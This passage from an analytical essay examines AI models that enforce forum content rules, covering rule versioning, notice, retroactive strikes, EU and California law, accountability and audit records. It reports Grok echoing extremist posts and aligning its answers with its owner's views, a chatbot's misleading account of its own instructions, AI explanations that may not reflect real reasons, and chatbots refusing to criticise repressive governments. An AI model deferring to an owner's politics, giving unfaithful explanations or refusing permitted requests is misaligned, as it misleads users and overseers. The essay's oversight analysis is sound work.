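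A company can drop a procedure it set for itself. In January 2025, Meta loosened its hate speech rules, and that April its Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews the company's content decisions, criticised it for acting hastily and departing from its regular procedure. Around the same time, Meta was automating reviews of the risks of new product features. According to Fortune (2025), human assessors had needed others' sign-off before an update could go out, but under the new system AI would make the assessment. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, said the reviews could be more efficient but warned that pushing too far would lower their quality. NPR's account, carried by WYSU (2025), attributes the change partly to a push to move faster amid competition from TikTok, OpenAI and others. Although this case involves product reviews rather than content rules,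 it supports the premise that a company will cut back human review once technology lets it.

Software can make a requirement harder to forget. The forum's system could block an edit until a second person approves it, and could hold larger edits for two weeks. In an emergency, a moderator could publish an edit at once, but it would expire after fourteen days unless the usual group approved it. The expiry date matters because busy people tend to leave temporary measures in place.

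Software can't make people discuss an edit seriously. They can approve it without reading it, and silence was enough to pass the spam proposal in 2018. Reviewers will contribute more if the forum shows them a sample of posts whose verdicts would flip and asks them to defend the new verdicts. They should include people who know the affected members, since the policy team may not recognise a joke between two old friends. The forum should decide which edits need the longer process by counting flipped verdicts against the approved baseline. Otherwise, an author could avoid the two-week wait by splitting one large change into ten small ones.

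## Notice, stability and the treatment of past conduct

A forum can discuss a rule change for two weeks and still treat a member unfairly if she first learns of it when her post is removed. She may think the new rule is good and still object that she had no chance to follow it. Legal philosophers have studied this complaint mostly in relation to governments, and many start from the work of Lon Fuller.

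### Fuller's requirements for rules

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), Fuller tells of a king named Rex who tries to make law and fails. The blog post *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008) lists eight ways to fail. A ruler can decide every case ad hoc, keep the rules from the people they bind, apply new rules to past conduct, write rules that people can't understand, contradict himself, demand the impossible, change the rules so often that nobody can plan around them, or enforce something other than what he announced.

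Fuller argued that a system has to avoid these failures to count as law, a claim that *Declaring Law* (2025) describes as controversial. His best-known critic, H. L. A. Hart, replied that a ruler could avoid all eight and still have wicked laws. Hart's point doesn't answer the forum member's complaint, which is that she couldn't follow the rule, whatever its merits. Fuller also meant his account to cover the rules of clubs, churches and schools, so it can apply to a forum even though a forum isn't a state and its members can leave.

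Near-free edits most threaten the requirement that rules stay reasonably constant. YouTube's public log of policy changes has eight entries from 2025 about its content rules. A careful user could keep up with eight changes a year, but few would keep up with fifty. Fuller thought that frequent changes and retroactive laws did similar harm. Someone who reads the forum's rules in spring and posts in autumn may be as surprised by an edit made in June as by one made the day after she posts.

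Rule changes are also less likely to be made public, because editing only the judge's instructions takes less work than also updating the public rules and telling members. Even companies that announce changes don't always do it in time. YouTube announced some changes in its log before they took effect, but it listed a stricter nudity policy from September 7, 2022 under October.

Fast edits can help with some of Fuller's other requirements. If a member points out that two clauses contradict each other, the forum can fix them the same day. If the public rules allow warnings about dishonest cheat sellers but the judge keeps removing those warnings, the forum can correct the judge's instructions at once, bringing enforcement closer to the announced rule.

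The forum can get most of these benefits without unsettling its members if it separates edits that change what members may post from edits that only make verdicts match the published rule. If four of its fifty edits a year change what members may post, members have only those four to learn, and the forum can introduce them on fixed dates, except in emergencies. The forum should sort edits by comparing verdicts before and after each one, because an author may sincerely call an edit a correction when it bans something new.

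### A post on Monday and an appeal on Friday

Suppose the forum bans selling cheats, except those for offline play. On Monday, a member posts a link to her shop, which sells only offline cheats. On Tuesday, the forum deletes the exemption. On Wednesday, the judge rechecks old posts and flags hers. The forum removes it and gives her a strike, a recorded violation that counts towards a ban. On Friday, a moderator hears her appeal.

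| Decision | Version that should govern |
|---|---|
| Removing the post | The text in force on Wednesday |
| Giving a strike | Monday's text, or a later one if it is more lenient |
| Deciding the appeal | The versions that governed the removal and the strike, with a separate check of whether Friday's text allows the post |

A post has effects for as long as people can see it, so whether to keep showing it is a decision about the future, which the current rule should govern. One could argue that Monday's text should govern the removal as well, since the member relied on it. But then the forum would keep her link while deleting an identical one that somebody else posted on Wednesday, even though readers could buy cheats just as easily through hers.

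The member still loses her post, and if it was a long guide or a video that earned her money, that could hurt more than a strike. The forum can soften the loss by warning her first, giving her a week to take out the link, and letting her keep a copy. When old posts that break a new rule do little harm, as with a rule about how to word titles, the forum can leave them alone.

A strike is different because it is meant to deter or to blame, and on Monday the member had no rule to break. Criminal law follows the same principle, and the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. A forum might argue that people who knowingly exploit gaps in the rules deserve punishment anyway, but it can send them a warning, which tells them about the new rule without counting towards a ban. If the member then leaves her link up for another week, she is knowingly breaking the rule, and the forum can fairly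 give her a strike.

The argument against retroactive punishment doesn't apply to retroactive leniency. If Monday's text had prohibited the link and Tuesday's allowed it, a strike on Wednesday would punish her for something the forum no longer prohibits. In criminal cases, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives offenders the benefit of a lighter penalty introduced after the offence. Fuller also accepted some retroactive laws. In his example, a statute voids any marriage certificate without an official stamp, and then the press that prints the stamps breaks down. A second statute validating the affected marriages would be retroactive, but it would repair an injustice.

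The forum may claim that Tuesday's edit only clarified the rule, so the strike isn't retroactive. If it kept a record of Monday's text and Monday's judge, it can test this claim by running them on the post several times. If the judge reliably passes the post, the edit changed the rule for this member, whatever its author intended. She also shouldn't get a strike if Monday's public rules allowed offline cheats while the judge's instructions prohibited them, because she could read only the public rules.

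If the moderator decided the appeal using only Friday's text, the forum could uphold a mistaken removal by rewriting the rule on Thursday, and the member would lose even though she had been right. Using only Wednesday's text could keep a correctly removed post down after the forum had restored the exemption on Thursday and no longer had a reason to hide it. The moderator therefore has to decide whether Wednesday's decisions were right when the forum made them, which settles the member's record, and whether the post may be visible now. If the removal was a mistake but Friday's text prohibits the post, the forum should clear her record and make a new removal decision, with new reasons.

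Real appeals can come much later than two days after the decision. The EU's Digital Services Act requires all but small platforms to give users at least six months to complain. A forum that edits its rules fifty times a year could make about 25 edits between a removal and the appeal.

### Rescanning old posts

Platforms have handled old content in different ways. In December 2020, YouTube began removing videos that falsely claimed fraud had changed the result of the US presidential election, but only if users had uploaded them on or after December 9. This spared users who had posted under the earlier rules, but it also left the same claim up if someone had posted it a day sooner. When YouTube tightened its rules on gambling and violent video game footage in November 2025, it applied them to older videos too. It could remove or age-restrict those videos, but this did not automatically bring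 a strike, according to the Herald-Standard's *YouTube Expanded Gambling Enforcement and Added New Limits for Graphic Gaming Clips*. YouTube emailed affected creators and let them appeal. This is close to the treatment proposed for the cheat seller, although creators whose older videos reach fewer viewers may still feel punished.

AI judges make it far more tempting to rescan an archive after every rule change. Paying people to do this would usually cost too much, but PolicyLM takes an average of 35 milliseconds per short message. At that rate, a single machine could reread ten million posts in about four days.

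Each rescan also gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. Suppose it wrongly flags an innocent post 0.1% of the time, and the forum rescans everything after each of the year's fifty edits. If the errors are independent, an innocent post has a 0.999^50, or about 95%, chance of surviving the year, so the forum would remove roughly one innocent post in twenty. Errors on the same post are probably correlated, so the total would be lower. Still, a harmless post from years ago shouldn't have to pass a new test every week. The forum can rescan only the posts that the edited clause could affect, and remove only those that the judge reliably passes under the old text and reliably flags under the new text.

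### Public rules and the text the judge reads

Even a member who reads the public rule before she posts may be judged under a longer text that she never sees. *Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026) traces how Facebook's public rules on hate speech grew from about 50 words in 2011 to 1,600 by the end of 2024, before the company cut them to about 1,300. Part of the growth came when Facebook published its internal guidelines in 2018. Monika Bickert, who ran its policy team, said that users should "understand where we draw these lines". A judge's instructions can reopen the gap between the public rules and the text used to enforce them, because they can include glossaries, examples of evasion and notes on past mistakes that few members would want to read.

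Companies have good reason to keep some of this secret, because disclosure helps people evade enforcement. If the forum publishes a glossary showing that "vitamins" means an aiming program, sellers will pick another word. Publishing the full instructions is even riskier when the judge is an open model that anyone can download. A seller could run the same model with the same instructions and rewrite an advertisement until it passed, and the forum would see only the final version.

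Secrecy gives limited protection, since sellers can learn by posting and seeing what survives, and that protection doesn't justify hiding what the forum prohibits. A useful test is whether an honest member would act differently if she knew the information being withheld. The owner of the offline cheat shop would have, so the forum should publish the end of the exemption. Publishing the glossary would mostly help sellers who already know they are breaking the rules, so it can stay private. The private text can help the judge recognise violations, but it shouldn't prohibit anything the public rules allow.

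In some cases, a company can disclose part of a rule and keep the rest secret. In a decision about a post from Colombia, Meta's Oversight Board recommended that the company publish examples from its secret list of slurs, including words that are harmful only in some contexts, and say that the examples were incomplete. Meta agreed. The examples showed users what kind of word was on the list but gave fairly little help to people looking for slurs that weren't on it.

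### Commands tailored to each situation

Members might not need to read the rules if a machine told them what the rules required. Legal scholars distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 50 miles per hour is a rule because it settles in advance what drivers may do, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard because police and courts work out what it means afterwards. Rules are easier to follow, but they fit some situations badly.

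Casey and Niblett (2015), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, predicted that technology would remove this trade-off. Lawmakers would set a goal, and machines would translate it into a huge catalogue of simple commands, or "micro-directives", covering every situation. Each person would receive the command that applied to her when she needed it. For example, a driver might see the permitted speed for the road she was on in the current weather.

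On the forum, the judge could check a draft before the member posts it and flag the link to her shop as not allowed. Each check would apply the current rule, so she wouldn't have to follow the edits. This is a strong answer to the worry that rules change too often for members to keep up. The forum would have to stand by the results, so that a member whose draft passed on Monday couldn't get a strike for it on Wednesday.

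But people often make plans well before they post. Someone who spends three months building a shop needs to know beforehand whether she can advertise it. Members also can't easily debate a rule they see only as separate answers to separate drafts, and two members who get different answers can't tell whether the forum had a good reason for treating them differently. Sellers could also keep submitting new versions until the judge passed one, unless the forum limited the number of checks.

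Tailored commands also depend on how well the machine interprets the goal. Eliot (2020), in *Robustness and Overcoming Brittleness of AI-Enabled Legal Micro-Directives*, treats their brittleness as an unsolved problem. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, argue that language models are not yet fit to help judges decide what contracts and statutes mean. A forum can tolerate more errors than a court, but a member who relies on a wrong answer is still worse off than one who could check the rule.

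In later work, Casey and Niblett extended the idea to contracts. In a "self-driving contract", the parties agree only on broad objectives, and a machine sets the specific terms at the time of performance, using information gathered after they signed. A platform's terms are a contract with its users, so a forum could replace its rules with "Post nothing that harms the community" and let the judge work out the rest. They compare such a contract to a self-driving car, which finds its own way to the passenger's destination. The comparison suits a forum poorly, because the forum would both set the objective and control the judge.

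### "Rules by the millions"

Keydar and colleagues argue that AI enforcement already applies a vast number of tiny, undisclosed rules. Platforms have made their written policies more specific so that users can predict which posts will be removed, but the models that enforce those policies weigh context, as a court does when it applies a standard. The researchers say that each pattern a model learned in training functions like a small rule, and that a verdict comes from millions of them acting together. They call this "rules by the millions". Nobody can look up which patterns decided a case, so users get neither the predictability of a rule nor the reasons a court would give for applying a standard.

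Researchers gave Google's Gemini a one-sentence definition of hate speech and an antisemitic claim that Jews own nearly all major American television channels. Gemini labelled the bare claim as hate speech, but answered "not hate speech" when the researchers added "According to NYT". When they attributed the claim to the political strategist Steve Bannon instead, Gemini labelled it as hate speech again. The definition didn't mention sources, so a user who had read it couldn't have predicted that the attribution would matter. Someone who discovered this pattern could try to evade the rule by putting a newspaper's name in front of the same claim.

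Keydar and colleagues conclude that the model responds reliably to relevant context and ignores noise. The three outputs they present are too few to establish that, because judges often change their verdicts on identical reruns. Part of the unpredictability also came from the prompt, since its short definition left Gemini a lot of discretion. A longer policy that explained how to treat quoted claims would have left it less.

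The word "rules" can also mislead, because a model's learned patterns are numerical and overlap, so a company couldn't publish them as a list. Human reviewers also rely on habits they can't fully explain, but a member can ask them for reasons and challenge those reasons. An AI judge's written explanation may not reflect how it reached the verdict. Members therefore need both the instructions and examples of real verdicts on borderline cases, which a forum can produce cheaply by running its judge on sample posts.

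### Notice under the Digital Services Act

EU law already requires some notice. The Digital Services Act, in the text published by the Council of the EU, applies to online services that host or transmit users' content. Article 14 requires a service's terms to describe its restrictions on that content and the tools it uses for moderation, including algorithmic ones. The service must also inform users of "any significant change" to the terms. The article sets no advance notice period and doesn't define "significant", although the Act's preamble gives changes to the rules on permitted content as an example.

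Article 17 requires a hosting service that removes a post, makes it less visible or suspends an account to give the user a statement of reasons by the date the restriction starts. When the reason is a breach of the terms, the statement must identify the term and explain why the content breaks it. The statement must also cover any use of automated means. Deceptive commercial spam is exempt. Small forums must follow both articles, but not the Act's separate rules on appeals.

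Whether an edit to a judge's instructions triggers the duty to notify depends on whether the edit departs from the published terms. The Act defines terms and conditions as the clauses that govern the contract with users, whatever their name or form. Even if private instructions to a model fall outside that definition, as a company could argue, a company that deletes the offline exemption from the instructions alone is imposing a restriction that its published terms don't describe, contrary to Article 14. To comply, it has to change the terms, and that change is probably significant enough to require notice. An edit that only brings verdicts into line with the published rule probably requires no notice, because the terms stay the same.

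The duty to notify users is weakest where verdicts change without an apparent change in the rules. If the forum moves an exception clause or replaces its judge, it may flip thousands of verdicts while its published terms remain general enough to stay accurate. Article 14 ties notice to changes in the terms, so users may not be told. Keydar and colleagues similarly argue that the Act covers both policies and enforcement but gives little guidance on closing the gap between them.

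The statement of reasons helps users after the service has acted, but Article 17 doesn't expressly require the service to say which version of a term it applied. The cheat seller's statement might cite the ban and link to Tuesday's text, leaving her to think she had broken the rule on Monday. The Act requires statements to be precise enough for users to appeal effectively, so she could argue that hers was too vague because it left out the date of the change.

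The appeal rules in Article 20 also don't specify which version of a platform's terms applies. A platform must reverse its decision if a complaint gives it sufficient grounds to conclude that the content doesn't break its terms, or shows that the user's conduct doesn't warrant the measure. The article thus treats content and conduct separately, which fits the distinction between removing a post and punishing its author. Platforms must also have qualified staff supervise these decisions and may not leave them entirely to automated systems.

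A user who got a retroactive strike might have a stronger case under another part of Article 14, which requires services to enforce their terms diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard for fundamental rights. *Using Terms and Conditions to Apply Fundamental Rights to Content Moderation* concludes that this duty could in principle bring those rights into disputes between users and platforms, provided regulators and courts tie it to established human rights standards. Punishing someone under a rule that didn't exist when she posted looks hard to defend as proportionate.

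### Safety frameworks under California's SB 53

California's duty to explain changes is stricter but covers far fewer documents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" if it has more than $500 million in annual revenue and trains models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The framework sets out how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving, for example, a biological weapon or an AI system that escapes its developer's control. A developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the change can take effect before the public hears of it.

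Most edits to a judge's instructions fall outside this duty. Rules about cheats, harassment or hate speech aren't part of a catastrophic risk framework, even when the company enforcing them is large enough to be covered by the law. The duty is more likely to apply to a judge that blocks requests for help with biological weapons, since that judge may be one of the safeguards the framework describes. If the framework includes the judge's instructions, or specifies what they must prohibit, changing that part could be a material modification. If the framework mentions only "automated safeguards against biological misuse", the developer can rewrite the instructions every day without changing the framework.

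SB 53 still requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks and prohibits materially false or misleading statements about that compliance. If an edit to the judge's instructions made the judge so permissive that the promised safeguard no longer worked, the developer could break the law without changing its framework. Outsiders would have trouble discovering this, because the law doesn't require the developer to publish those instructions or report how the judge's verdicts changed.

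SB 53 offers a workable compromise on secrecy for the documents it covers. Developers may redact a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A platform could treat its judge's instructions the same way, publishing the prohibitions and exceptions and marking where it has withheld a glossary of sellers' code words.

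## Who is answerable for a rule and its verdicts

A forum member can read every published rule and still not know who is responsible when the judge wrongly removes her post. Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must explain a decision, can correct it, and faces consequences if it was wrong, such as a court order or losing a vote among the forum's members.

Transparency and traceability are easier to achieve than answerability. A forum is transparent if outsiders can see how it works, for example by reading the AI judge's instructions. Its verdicts are traceable if someone can work out which instructions and model produced them. A forum could publish its instructions and store every old version, yet leave all complaints unanswered. A volunteer who runs a small forum alone might publish little and keep no records, but members can write to her, she can restore a post, and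 they can replace her if she refuses. Without records, though, she may have to guess what went wrong.

### Four people behind one removal

Suppose a member posts a warning about a dishonest cheat seller. The rules allow such warnings, but the judge removes it. Four parties contributed to that verdict. The policy author had recently extended the ban from offering cheats to "offering or promoting" them, while keeping the exception for warnings. An engineer turned the policy into instructions for the judge and shortened the exception to save computing costs. The company that supplies the model had updated it. A manager approved the release because the judge agreed with the experts on 95% of the golden set, which contained no warnings.

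Each of them can say somebody else is responsible, because the author did write an exception, the engineer's version passed the test, the supplier has never seen the forum's rules, and the manager relied on the test. Palla and colleagues warn that policy-as-prompt makes responsibility harder to assign because it blurs these roles. Engineers who refine prompts help decide what a policy means, often without training in policy, while policy writers have to learn how models respond to wording. Palla and colleagues suggest that companies may come to employ "AI policy translators" who work between the two teams. That would at least make one person responsible for a step that neither team fully owns.

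The member shouldn't have to work out who is responsible. The manager should answer to her, because the manager could have delayed the release or asked for more tests, and can then demand explanations from the others. But a small forum has little power over a large supplier and may not learn of an update. If the forum downloads an open model and runs it on its own machines, the supplier can no longer change the model, but the forum becomes more responsible for how well it works.

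### Changing one part at a time

The forum can often find out which change caused the removal by restoring one part to its earlier version, keeping the other two fixed, and running the judge on the post again. It should repeat each run several times because the verdict can vary even when nothing has changed.

| Result of restoring one old part at a time | What the forum can conclude |
|---|---|
| Only the old instructions bring the post back | The removal depended on the engineer's edit |
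| Either the old policy or the old model brings it back | The removal needed both changes, so neither explains it alone |
| No single old part brings it back | More than one change was enough by itself, or the old system would have removed the post too |
| Verdicts vary from run to run under every version | The forum can't attribute this removal to any one change |

Three parts that each have an old and a new version make eight combinations. Running each ten times takes 80 calls, which cost 80 cents at a cent per call. But if the supplier has withdrawn the old model, the forum can run only four of the eight and can't directly test the effect of the update. If the judge removes the post in six of ten runs under the old version and seven of ten under the new one, the difference could easily be chance. The more useful question is then who allowed such an inconsistent judge to remove posts without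 a person checking.

Finding the cause doesn't settle who was at fault. Restoring the author's old sentence might bring the warning post back, even though any careful reader would have left it up under the new sentence. In that case the edit contributed to the removal, but the author did nothing wrong. The manager still has to ask whether the author wrote clearly, whether the engineer preserved the meaning, whether the supplier announced its update, and why nobody tested the judge on warnings.

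### What a judge's explanation can show

The judge's explanation for removing the post can help the policy author improve the rule. For example, an explanation that naming a cheat promotes it suggests that "promoting" is too vague. Chakrabarti and colleagues used their labelling tool's explanations in this way when they revised CoPE's training policies. A false explanation would have helped them just as much if it had led to a clearer draft.

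The member needs the real reason for the verdict, but the explanation may not contain it. A language model writes a reason as it writes any other text, and can produce a plausible one for either verdict. In Weng and colleagues' public-health case, for example, someone who read only the judge's remark about copyright wouldn't have known that a reworded policy had changed the verdict.

A model's account of its own instructions can be just as unreliable. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the software developer Willison describes a chatbot that failed to show its instructions when a user asked for them. The user then asked a leading question, whether the instructions prohibited it from showing them, and the chatbot answered "Yes." Willison later added that a display fault may have caused the failure.

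A forum can test part of a judge's explanation by deleting the clause the judge cited and running the post again. If the judge still removes the post, the verdict didn't depend on that clause. If the judge now allows the post, the forum should also try deleting an unrelated clause, since any edit might have had the same effect.

Chakrabarti and colleagues want to train CoPE to explain its verdicts, partly to increase users' trust. That trust would be misplaced if training made the explanations more convincing without making them more accurate. For an appeal, it is safer to have a person write down why the post breaks the rule. The member can dispute that justification and somebody at the forum has to defend it, although it doesn't describe what happened inside the model.

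### Who may edit the rule

Even if the forum could explain every verdict, it would still have to decide who may change the rule. When hundreds of reviewers enforced a policy, nobody could change it alone, because trainers and supervisors had to pass the change on. When a model enforces it, anyone who can save the policy file can change enforcement for everyone. An engineer given access to fix formatting can also rewrite a prohibition. The forum may believe that its policy team makes the rules, while its software lets twenty other people change them.

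Two incidents involving Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, show how this can go wrong. In May 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions, such as one about business software, with remarks about claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. According to xAI's statement, quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's instructions at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the edit had circumvented xAI's existing review process for such changes.

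xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks to stop employees changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. It didn't name the person responsible or explain how they had avoided the review. The company corrected the fault and partly explained it, but outsiders couldn't tell whether anyone faced consequences. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for a controversy in February. Igor Babuschkin of xAI said in a since-deleted post, quoted by Willison, that an employee had changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation".

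The July incident began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, when a software update added a set of old instructions to the ones Grok was using. The next day Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI's staff noticed the problem that morning, but the update was live for 16 hours. By testing Grok with parts of the instructions removed, they traced the behaviour to a few lines, according to the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). One line told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which led it to echo extremist posts.

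xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in a passage that appears in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). Its experiments don't establish that. They held the model fixed and changed the instructions, so they could show that certain lines were necessary for the behaviour, but not how a different model would have responded to the same lines. Musk himself had said that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", which suggests that the model may have contributed too.

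After the July incident, xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and said it would publish the new prompt. But it had already promised in May to publish its prompts, and Willison found that the line about political correctness was missing from the published history, which xAI was updating by hand. Anyone who checked that history on July 8 would not have seen the instructions Grok was following. The promise to review prompt edits may not have covered the July change either, because the old instructions came back through an update to other code.

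xAI (2026) has since published a safety framework that makes named "risk owners" responsible for reducing identified risks and counts system prompts among its safeguards. The framework doesn't specify who may edit those prompts. Since it deals with severe dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, xAI may have settled the question elsewhere.

Grok was writing replies, not judging posts, so these incidents don't show how often a judge's instructions go wrong. But a judge also follows whatever instructions it receives, and one unreviewed edit or a fault in the surrounding code could change its verdicts across a whole platform just as quickly. The change would probably last longer, because millions of people could see what Grok wrote, whereas usually only the post's author learns that a judge has removed it. If someone told a judge to remove criticism of the platform's owner, each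 critic might think the removal was an isolated mistake.

### Pressure from owners, advertisers and governments

A review process protects a rule from a rogue employee but not from the person who runs the company. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how reporters asked Grok 41 political questions under instructions xAI had used at different times. In June 2025, Musk objected when Grok said that right-wing violence in the United States "tends to be more deadly", and he promised a fix. Under July 6 instructions to be "politically incorrect", Grok instead associated the left with more violent incidents. By July 11, its answers had moved to the right on more than half the questions, although it still leaned left on social topics such as abortion. A business version of Grok, which ran without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers.

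An AI judge could favour its owner's side without anyone ordering an edit or telling it to, if it had a tendency like the one xAI found in Grok 4. When users asked Grok for its opinion, it would search for what xAI or Musk had said and align itself with the company, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2025). xAI changed the instructions so that Grok would rely on its own analysis.

Advertisers and governments have less direct control, and platforms used to be able to refuse their requests on technical grounds. If a soft drinks company asked a platform to hide posts about a boycott of its products, the platform could reply that its systems couldn't do that. This was often true when complying meant training a classifier for one customer. With a judge, the platform could comply by adding a sentence to its policy. Chakrabarti and colleagues observe that models like CoPE remove technical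 constraints "as an excuse for inaction or inconsistency". This helps users who ask for something reasonable, such as a rule against a new form of harassment. But platforms could also protect users by giving the same excuse to advertisers and governments that made unreasonable requests. A platform that turns down an advertiser now has to admit that it is unwilling, and somebody has to take responsibility for the lost business.

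Refusing a government can have far more serious consequences, especially if the platform has staff in the country. AI judges also make it cheap to enforce a different policy in each country. A platform can use this to respect local customs, or to remove criticism of a government only where that government demands it. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite a 2023 report by Freedom House, a group that monitors political rights, which found that laws in at least 21 countries require or encourage platforms to use machine learning to remove disfavoured political, social or religious speech. Russia's communications regulator already uses machine learning to filter content, and the researchers acknowledge that CoPE could make such systems more effective.

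They suggest that developers release such models under licences that prohibit mass surveillance and allow the developer to restrict the model if a user breaks the terms. They concede that these terms are hard to enforce and expect them to help mainly where governments respect the rule of law. The licence is therefore least likely to deter the governments most likely to misuse a judge, and a developer can't take back a model that a government has already downloaded. The licence may still discourage companies in countries with working courts from selling censorship services to those governments.

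Political influence could also enter through the model itself. *AI models may be stifling political speech, a study warns* (Constantin, 2026) describes an Oversight Board study that found leading chatbots twice as likely to refuse when users asked them to criticise repressive governments. Refusing to write criticism is different from removing it, but a platform that uses one of these models as a judge should test whether it treats posts about different governments alike, because reading the policy would not reveal such a bias.

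### Appeals that go to another machine

For most users, accountability depends on whether an appeal works. Camille Hanson ran an English-teaching business from Portugal on Facebook and Instagram, where she had nearly a million followers. In March 2026, Meta flagged her accounts and accused her of fraud and deception but never told her which post was the problem, according to Notebookcheck. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not request another review. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes the appeal as automated.

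In another case, Meta deleted Athenia Rodney's accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took control of them. Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, sent identity documents, complained to a US regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until *The New York Times* intervened. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

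Meta replied that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper raised, so these cases are not evidence against AI models that judge by reading a policy. A handful of examples also can't show how common wrongful bans are. But they do show what happens when users can't reach anyone with the power to correct a mistake. Rodney got a hearing only because a newspaper took up his case, and few users can count on that.

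Automated appeals are weakest when the same judge rereads the same post under the same instructions. If a judge changes 5% of its verdicts on a rerun, as DeepSeek-V3.2 did in Weng and colleagues' experiment, it would restore only about 50 of every 1,000 wrongly removed posts. The number might be higher, since wrong verdicts are often borderline. A different model would catch more mistakes, but it would also overturn some correct removals. Neither model could have discovered from the posted material alone that Rodney's accounts had been hacked, so an appeal has to let the user add information, and somebody has to be able to check it.

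*Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) sets out eight recommendations from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Users should be able to appeal and provide context, and human moderators should decide appeals promptly. Companies should disclose when they use automation, audit it for bias, and publish assessments of its effects on human rights. They should also audit outside vendors by the same standards, which would extend responsibility to the model supplier. To show that audits are needed, York and McSherry cite leaked Meta documents, according to which the company's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. The two recommendations for governments are that lawmakers should not require automated moderation and that policymakers should not dictate platforms' designs to favour or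 suppress particular expression.

EU law may require less than the EFF asks for. The Digital Services Act requires staff to supervise appeals, but its preamble applies the phrase "subject to human review" to complaint systems, not to each complaint. An analysis in Verfassungsblog (2024) concludes that people could supervise at a higher level without examining every case. If so, a platform could let an AI judge decide most appeals while its staff check samples and error rates. The staff might notice that the judge handles a whole category badly, but they would review the case of someone in Rodney's position only if it was in the sample.

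Human review is expensive, but only a small part of a platform's decisions are appealed. If a platform removes a million posts a day and users appeal 2% of the removals, reviewing those 20,000 appeals at five minutes each would take about 1,700 hours, or the daily work of some 210 people. A large company can afford that. One with less money could reserve human review for account bans and other decisions that cost people their income or their photographs, and let a second model handle appeals about single posts. The people who hear appeals also need a way to report a bad rule. If they may only check whether a verdict matches the text, they will have to uphold every removal that follows from a badly written rule.

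### The Oversight Board's inquiry

Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company on individual posts, and it recently began reviewing account bans too. In the Oversight Board's *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, a Board member describes a "constant drumbeat" of users who can't see why they lost their accounts and are desperate to find a human being. The Board selected its first such case, about abuse of public figures, on January 20, 2026, and on June 4 published a ruling that upheld Meta's decision (Oversight Board, *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*, 2026). A body that takes more than four months over a case can correct a policy or set a precedent, but it can't hear appeals from everyone who loses an account.

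In October 2026, the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced research on the enforcement system as a whole, which will lead to guidance for all companies that use language models as moderators. The Board asked the public how platforms should test and audit these systems, when they should pass a case to a person, and how appeals should work. In March it had welcomed Meta's plans, partly because language models might give users better explanations, but it had also called for independent oversight and data on the system's performance. Some respondents want more consistent removals as well as fewer mistakes. CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, wants platforms to enforce their rules equally against accounts with large followings.

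The Board does not appear to have published any findings by early December 2026. Its report could be unusually well informed, because Meta has given it early access to the new enforcement system. However, Meta funds the Board, and outsiders may be unable to check its conclusions because the access is confidential.

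## Version records and audit trails

A version record is the information a platform saves when its judge returns a verdict. Anyone who later reviews that verdict, whether an outside body like the Oversight Board or a moderator hearing an appeal, depends on this record. It should let an outsider identify the rule in force at the time and rerun it on the same post as closely as possible. It should also show who changed the rule, what they changed, why, and on what evidence.

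### What a version record contains

Suppose the forum is about to release version 13 of its cheat rule. Sellers have stopped writing "for sale" and now post hints such as "message me if you're tired of losing", so the new version tells the judge to treat indirect offers as sales. The forum's record might look like this.

| Field | Entry for version 13 |
|---|---|
| Full instructions | Everything sent to the judge, including the policy, the glossary and the output format |
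| Judge | Open model with 9 billion parameters, file downloaded on 3 August 2026 |
| Settings | Temperature zero; two retries after a malformed answer, then a person decides |
| Threshold | Remove at a score of 0.8 or more |
| First-stage filter | Classifier version 4, which passes on any post scoring above 0.05 |
| Change | Adds "including indirect or coded offers" to the ban on selling cheats |
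| Reason | Sellers are avoiding the words "for sale" (42 member reports in October) |
| Test results | 10,000 posts, 180 changed verdicts; experts prefer the new verdict on 120 and the old on 60 |
| Author | M. Dunne, policy team |
| Approver | K. Farouk, head of moderation |
| Dates | Approved 9 November 2026, in force from 16 November |

Each verdict then needs only a short entry with the post's ID, the time, the version number, the score and the action taken. At 200 bytes an entry, a million verdicts a day add up to 73 gigabytes a year, which fits on a laptop. The version number should stay out of the prompt because version labels may make AI judges harsher.

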